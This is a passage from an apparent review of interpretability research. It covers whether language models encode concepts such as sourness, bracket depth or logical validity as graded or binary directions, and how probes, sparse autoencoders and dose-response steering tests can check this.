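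The question of gradients or steps also applies to concepts arranged in a circle, such as the days of the week. The seven days could be separate points on the circle, or the model could also use the positions between them, for a time such as late Monday night. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines this with 32,799 extracts from web pages that end in the name of a day. Activations from ordinary text can fall between two days, but this may be because the surrounding words shift all seven days together. To remove any such shift, the researchers replaced the final word of each extract with each of the seven days in turn and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The study favours separate spokes, one for each day, over a continuous ring.

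### What sparse autoencoders add

All these methods begin with a labelled concept. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, because it learns its own directions and uses them to approximate each activation vector x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The vector b and the directions d₁, d₂, … are the same for every input, while the values f₁, f₂, … change. Most of these values are zero for any given input, so only a few directions are active at once. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) calls each learned direction a latent and reserves "feature" for a concept the model uses, because a latent may not match such a concept.

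Researchers often describe an input by listing its active latents, which treats each one as binary. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* shows that such a list can miss the order of items. The study used a small transformer trained to copy two items in the right order. An earlier study, *Order by Scale*, found that this kind of model can store the order in the relative sizes of the two items' vectors. For example, twice as much of A as of B might mean "A, then B", and the reverse would mean "B, then A". Both orders then use the same two directions, so a list of active latents can't distinguish them.

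In one autoencoder, the value of a single latent correlated at 0.81 with the model's attention to the first item minus its attention to the second. For 98% of the latents, the correlation was below 0.004 in size. Scaling this latent's value up or down swapped the two items in 50% of all outputs, and in 78% of those where the latent was active. The value therefore affects the output, at least in this toy model.

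However, the order of two items is a yes-or-no matter, so the graded value here carries binary information. Finding a graded latent therefore doesn't show that the underlying concept comes in degrees.

Larger models can also divide a scale among several latents. For bracket depth in Gemma-2-2B, Bassi and Tomar found one latent that responds only at depth 0, one whose value rises with depth and one that peaks at the greatest depth. The level then depends on which latents are active, and any one latent's value can rise and then fall. For order of magnitude, none of the top 20 latents rose or fell steadily at any tested layer in either Gemma model. Checking latents one at a time could therefore miss a graded concept even if a gradient exists along another direction.

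### Graded, separable or neither

None of these studies compared how well a line and a step fit the same held-out projections, so the verdicts below rely on indirect evidence. "Separable" means that the activations distinguish some levels but have not been shown to form a gradient along one direction.

| Concept | Verdict | Main reason | Comparison still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Graded over three levels, with a bend | Neutral texts fall between the extremes that define the axis | Order within positive and within negative texts |
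| Preference between tasks | Graded | The correlation is too high for a step, unless utilities form two groups | Correlation among harmless tasks alone |
| Plausibility of events | Graded, but perhaps only in confidence | Disputed cases fall between the clusters | Order among probable events alone |
| Table column | Separable, probably graded | Probes identify all nine levels, mostly along one line | Order and spacing of the columns |
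| Order of magnitude in web text | Separable, shape unclear | A probe predicts it, but the centroids look disorganised | Average held-out projection at each level |
| Preference between sentence forms | Separable | The gap grows with preference, but so do differences in wording | Both versions of the same sentences in each tier |
| Strength of clinical evidence | Separable, mostly by wording | Word counts do better, and probes fail on a new grading system | Claims with matched wording but different grades |
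| Bracket depth | Separable, close to a step | Depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical | Order among depths above 0 |
| Days and months | Neither | They form a circle | None for a single direction |

Of the concepts in earlier sections, crowd size in images is graded, concreteness is separable at several points on its scale, and language proficiency is separable mainly within familiar collections of essays.

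## Testing whether a model uses the direction

A probe can recover sourness from a model's activations even if the rest of the model doesn't use it. Lee and colleagues therefore split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Representation formation means that a linear function of the embedding recovers the concept, which is what probes and projections test. Representation use means that a specified change to the embedding produces the matching change in the model's output. For example, moving the activations for a bland soup towards the sour end of the direction should make the model describe the soup as more sour.

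A concept can be readable from a model's activations and still fail a test of whether the model uses it. Tayebi Arasteh could read the strength of clinical evidence from the activations of all 22 models, but the models did no better than chance when asked to state the grade. Steering six of them along a direction for the grade had no more effect than steering along matched random directions (p = 0.39). *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a similar case in tool-calling agents, where a probe had an AUC of 0.99 but the model still failed to act.

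An intervention can fail even if the model uses the concept. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) found in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that steering usually worked in only one layer or a few, so a researcher could easily choose the wrong layer. The direction may also be wrong. If the clinical direction mostly encoded wording, there is little reason to expect steering along it to change a model's judgment of the evidence.

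### A dose-response test

A dose-response test steers the model at several strengths to show how the output changes with strength, whereas steering at a single strength shows only whether the output changes. Let v be the displacement from the "no" centroid to the "yes" centroid at some layer, and let α be the steering strength, or dose.

1. Choose the direction and the layer on one set of prompts, and run the test on another.
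2. Choose several doses, including zero and some negative ones. If v keeps its original length, a dose of 1 moves the average "no" item to the "yes" centroid.
3. Add αv to the activations, let the model finish its computation, and measure the concept in the output, for example by asking for a sourness rating from 0 to 4.
4. Repeat with many random directions of the same length.
5. Check outputs that should stay the same, such as ratings of temperature or the model's predictions on ordinary text.

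Step 3 has to use the model's output because steering always changes the probe's reading. As Lee and colleagues show, adding αv raises the dot product of the activation with v by α‖v‖², whatever the later layers do. In the original six-food example, v was (3, 4), so a dose of α = 1 raises the dot product by 25.

*Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (Cho, 2026) illustrates the problem. "Some" often implies "not all", but "warm" rarely implies "not hot". Cho sorted 121 such word pairs into five grades by the strength of the implication and pushed the activations for each sentence towards the implied meaning. When every pair got the same push, the models' preferences afterwards were unrelated to their original ones. When higher grades got stronger pushes, the correlation between the two was 0.27 to 0.39 across the four models. Cho concludes that the models encode graded sensitivity,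 but the pushes were already scaled by grade, so a graded result is not surprising. Cho also measured the preferences by comparing the moved vectors with those of other sentences, not by letting the model respond, and acknowledges this second limitation.

Random directions can be too weak a control, because activations hardly vary along most of them. A stricter control is to shuffle the labels, compute a new centroid difference and scale it to the length of v.

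Knowing how large the effect should be also helps. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, judges steering by how closely it reproduces the effect of actually changing the input. The method shifts an activation until the probe gives the value expected for the changed input. For sourness, a researcher could shift the activation for a description of a mild soup until the probe gives its reading for a very sour soup, then compare the model's output with its output for an actual description of a very sour soup.

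### The shapes that theory predicts

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out how a model's output should change with the steering strength. Their theory covers a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly and has no layers between the steered vector and the output. It also assumes that each concept is a separate set of tokens and that each context contains only one concept.

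In this model, steering changes the score of each token z by αM(z), apart from a constant that is the same for every token. M(z) is the token's average log-probability in the contexts with the concept, minus its average in the contexts without it. After the softmax, the token's probability is

p_α(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) e^(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over all tokens. Differentiating gives the rate at which the probability changes with the dose:

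p_α(z) × (M(z) − the average of M, weighted by the current probabilities)

A token therefore gains probability only while its M is above the average. But a higher dose shifts probability towards tokens with a high M, which raises the average. Eventually the average exceeds the M of most tokens, and their probabilities start to fall.

| Measurement | Predicted shape as the dose rises |
|---|---|
| Probability of the target concept | An S-shaped rise |
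| Probability of most single tokens | A rise, then a fall |
| Cross-entropy (prediction error) on ordinary text | A U with its lowest point at zero |
| Cross-entropy at very large doses | A plateau |

The U shape means that steering always makes general predictions worse. At small doses, the damage grows roughly with the square of the dose. The plateau comes from a separate result for real transformers, which rescale their activations before computing the output. At a very large dose, this rescaling leaves almost nothing but v, so the output no longer depends on the prompt.

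If a researcher measures only the probability of "sour", it could drop at high doses because "vinegary" has replaced "sour". Adding up the probabilities of many words for sourness would avoid this problem.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predictions on 11 language models and 12 concepts, including joy and evil. The rise and fall of single tokens, the U, and the plateau appeared in most settings. The S-shape appeared less reliably, and they call it only "partially verified". To measure it, they sampled 32 responses to each of 12 prompts at every dose and had another language model judge whether each response expressed the concept.

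Some of the departures came from the judge. Steering a small Gemma model towards evil made the measured level of evil rise, dip and rise again. The early rise was mostly a mistake, because the judge had counted responses with words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. More precise instructions to the judge removed most of it. A bend in a dose-response curve can therefore come from the measurement rather than the model.

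### Why the curve does not reveal the encoding

The response curve depends on everything between the intervention and the output, as well as on how the concept is encoded. A smooth response therefore doesn't by itself show that the encoding is graded, nor does a sudden one show that it is binary.

In Bigelow and colleagues' model of the last step, each unit of dose adds a constant amount to the log-odds of an answer, so the probability follows a logistic curve. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by asking whether it would make statements typical of, for example, a psychopath. Their full model, which also accounts for the number of examples in the prompt, predicted the probabilities at held-out doses with a correlation of 0.98. The relationship did not hold at large doses, and they tested only binary concepts.

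Suppose two models, A and B, answer the question "Is this soup sour?" In both, the log-odds of "yes" rise linearly with the dose, but the slope is four times as steep in B.

| Dose | Model A: log-odds | Model A: "yes" | Model B: log-odds | Model B: "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | −16 | Under 0.1% |
| 0.25 | −2 | 12% | −8 | Under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 88% | 8 | Over 99.9% |
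| 1 | 4 | 98% | 16 | Over 99.9% |

Suppose model A has a binary encoding, with every real soup at a position equivalent to a dose of 0 or 1. The doses in between create activations that no real soup produces, but the output still changes smoothly. Model B has a graded encoding, with the five levels of sourness at the five positions in the table, but its output curve looks like a step. Judging the encoding by the output curve would give the wrong answer for both models.

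Plotting log-odds instead of probabilities removes the bend that the softmax causes, so both models give straight lines. But those lines still don't show where real soups lie.

Earlier layers can also bend the curve. Suppose an activation has a length of 10 and the researcher adds a vector at right angles to it. If the next layer rescales the result to length 1, the part along the added vector is 0.71 after adding 10 units and 0.89 after adding 20. The first 10 units have almost four times the effect of the next 10, even if every other step is linear. A later layer could also contain a threshold that turns a gradual change into a jump. The choice of layer can even reverse the effect, as in Cacioli's experiment with number categories.

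Asking for a rating instead of a yes/no answer helps only partly. An average rating of 2 could mean that the model usually answers 2, or that it answers 0 half the time and 4 the other half, so the researcher should look at the whole distribution. Even consistent middling ratings may not reflect a graded encoding, because later layers could turn uncertainty about a yes-or-no fact into a middling rating.

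A better test of degree is to swap values between real items. Lee and colleagues describe interventions that replace one part of an activation with the same part from another input. In the six-food example, yoghurt has a projection of 5.0 and lemon has 8.6. A researcher could give each food's activation the other's projection and leave everything else unchanged. If the model uses position within the sour group, its sourness rating should rise for yoghurt and fall for lemon. If the encoding is binary, the changes should average to zero over many pairs. Swaps along random directions provide the baseline.

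This test keeps each projection within the range of real foods and both foods on the same side of the boundary. It still can't separate degree of sourness from confidence, because the model's confidence that a food is sour might also be higher for lemon.

### Logical validity and plausibility

An intervention can also work because the direction overlaps with that of another concept. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is true. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid (assuming that canines exist) but has an absurd conclusion. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, gave 1,280 short arguments of this kind to ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-32B was much more accurate when validity and plausibility agreed:

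| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% correct | 61% correct |
| Invalid argument | 68% correct | 98% correct |

The researchers define the content effect as the average of the two accuracy gaps, which is 0.35 here. A value of 0 would mean that plausibility makes no difference to accuracy.

The validity direction is the average activation just before the model's answer for arguments it classified as valid, minus the average for those it classified as invalid. This grouping follows the model's own answers, even when they were wrong. The plausibility direction was computed the same way from a separate task, in which the model classified single statements as true or false.

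In the two models the researchers analysed most closely, the directions had cosine similarities of 0.48 to 0.64 (angles of about 61° to 50°), averaged over the layers where steering flipped more than 75% of the answers. As controls, they built directions for whether a request is harmless and whether one term is broader than another. The similarities of these controls to the validity direction were much weaker, between −0.17 and 0.13.

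Steering along one concept's direction also changed judgments of the other concept. Adding or subtracting the plausibility vector flipped most validity judgments in some late layers, and the validity vector did the same to judgments of truth. Nine of the ten models had at least one layer where this cross-steering flipped more than 75% of the answers. In the tenth, Qwen3-4B, it flipped about half.

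The angle between the plausibility and validity vectors could alone account for much of this. Suppose the two vectors have the same length and the model changes its answer halfway between the "valid" and "invalid" centroids. A plausibility vector whose cosine with the validity vector is 0.56 then moves an activation 56% of the way from one centroid to the other, just enough to flip an average answer. Steering adds evidence that the later layers respond to the part the two directions share.

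That shared part may come from the similar meanings of the answers rather than from a confusion between logic and truth. "Valid" and "true" both mean roughly "correct", and because the labels are based on the model's answers, each direction partly represents the answer the model is about to give. The harmlessness control is some evidence against a general direction for approval, since "harmless" is also a favourable answer. But neither control has answers that mean "correct" and "incorrect". A better control would be an unrelated question with the answers "true" and "false", such as whether a sentence is in the past tense.

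Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, more similar directions predicted a larger content effect (p = 0.017), which supports a link with the bias itself. But asking the models to reason step by step reduced the content effect (from 0.35 to 0.10 in Qwen2.5-32B) without significantly changing the similarity. Overlapping directions are therefore not enough to produce a strong bias.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They subtracted the average activation in the truth task from the average in the validity task and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations. In Qwen2.5-32B, this lowered the content effect to 0.07 and left accuracy at about 82%. They chose the layer based on its results, so part of the improvement could be luck.

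The cross-steering experiments applied each vector at only one strength and measured only whether the answer flipped, so they test whether the models use the directions, but not whether the models use degrees of validity or plausibility.

### Steering correlated concepts

If the sour direction overlaps with a direction for fruit, steering could raise sourness ratings by making a dish seem fruitier. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that reading and steering together make a stronger test than either alone. But a direction for fruit could pass both tests for sourness if most of the sour foods are fruit.

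The researcher should therefore steer along each direction separately and measure both concepts each time. Suppose the directions s (sour) and f (fruit) each have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.6, the same as that between the salty and umami axes in *Epicure*. Moving 1 unit along s also moves the activation 0.6 units along f. Subtracting this overlap from s leaves s − 0.6f, which has length 0.8 and is at right angles to f. If steering along this remainder still raises sourness ratings and leaves fruitiness ratings unchanged, fruit is unlikely to explain the rise in sourness.

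The subtraction is only a partial solution, because it depends on how angles are measured and removes only the correlated concepts that the researcher has thought of. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* points out that steering one feature inevitably disturbs others when a model stores many features in shared directions.

A sparse autoencoder can help find the overlap without a list of candidates. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) starts with a probe direction that changes a model's behaviour, then tests whether the autoencoder latents most closely aligned with that direction are the ones that cause the change. They may not be, because a small component of the direction could have a large effect on later layers.

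### What use means for static embeddings

A static embedding of foods has no later layers, so there is no output to steer. If another model, such as a recipe recommender, takes the embeddings as input, a researcher can run the dose-response test on that model. Otherwise, "use" can only mean that ranking or retrieving items along the axis gives correct results.

Statistical significance is a poor guide to whether a direction is useful in practice. In *Epicure*, the protein axis ranked held-out ingredients with a ρ of 0.40, which means it put about 64% of pairs in the right order if both variables are roughly normal. For sour, the held-out d was 0.58. If 80 of 1,000 foods are sour and the projections are normal with equal spreads, only about five of the top 20 foods on the axis would be sour. Chance would give one or two, but a cook would still find the list unhelpful.

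The embeddings in the follow-up *Epicure* study separate cuisines much better. In the version that combines recipes and chemistry, the average held-out d for eight regional cuisines was 2.70. Under the same assumptions, nearly all of the top 20 ingredients would belong to the right cuisine, and a binary encoding is enough to produce that result.

The follow-up also has a counterpart to steering, which rotates an ingredient's embedding towards a target by a chosen angle and looks up the nearest ingredients. Rotating rice towards South Asian cuisine, for example, gives curry leaf, urad dal, chana dal and fenugreek seed. As the angle increases, the results shift from ingredients close to rice to ingredients close to the target.

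A rotation between any two vectors passes through every angle in between, so this gradual change isn't evidence of a graded encoding. The results can also change suddenly just because the list contains few ingredients in some regions. To test for degree, a researcher could rotate the vector for yoghurt towards the sour end in small steps and have people taste the foods retrieved at each step. If the encoding is graded, the foods should get steadily sourer, and more so than with random targets. For a plain ranking, the equivalent test is whether the sour foods nearest the top taste sourer than those further down.
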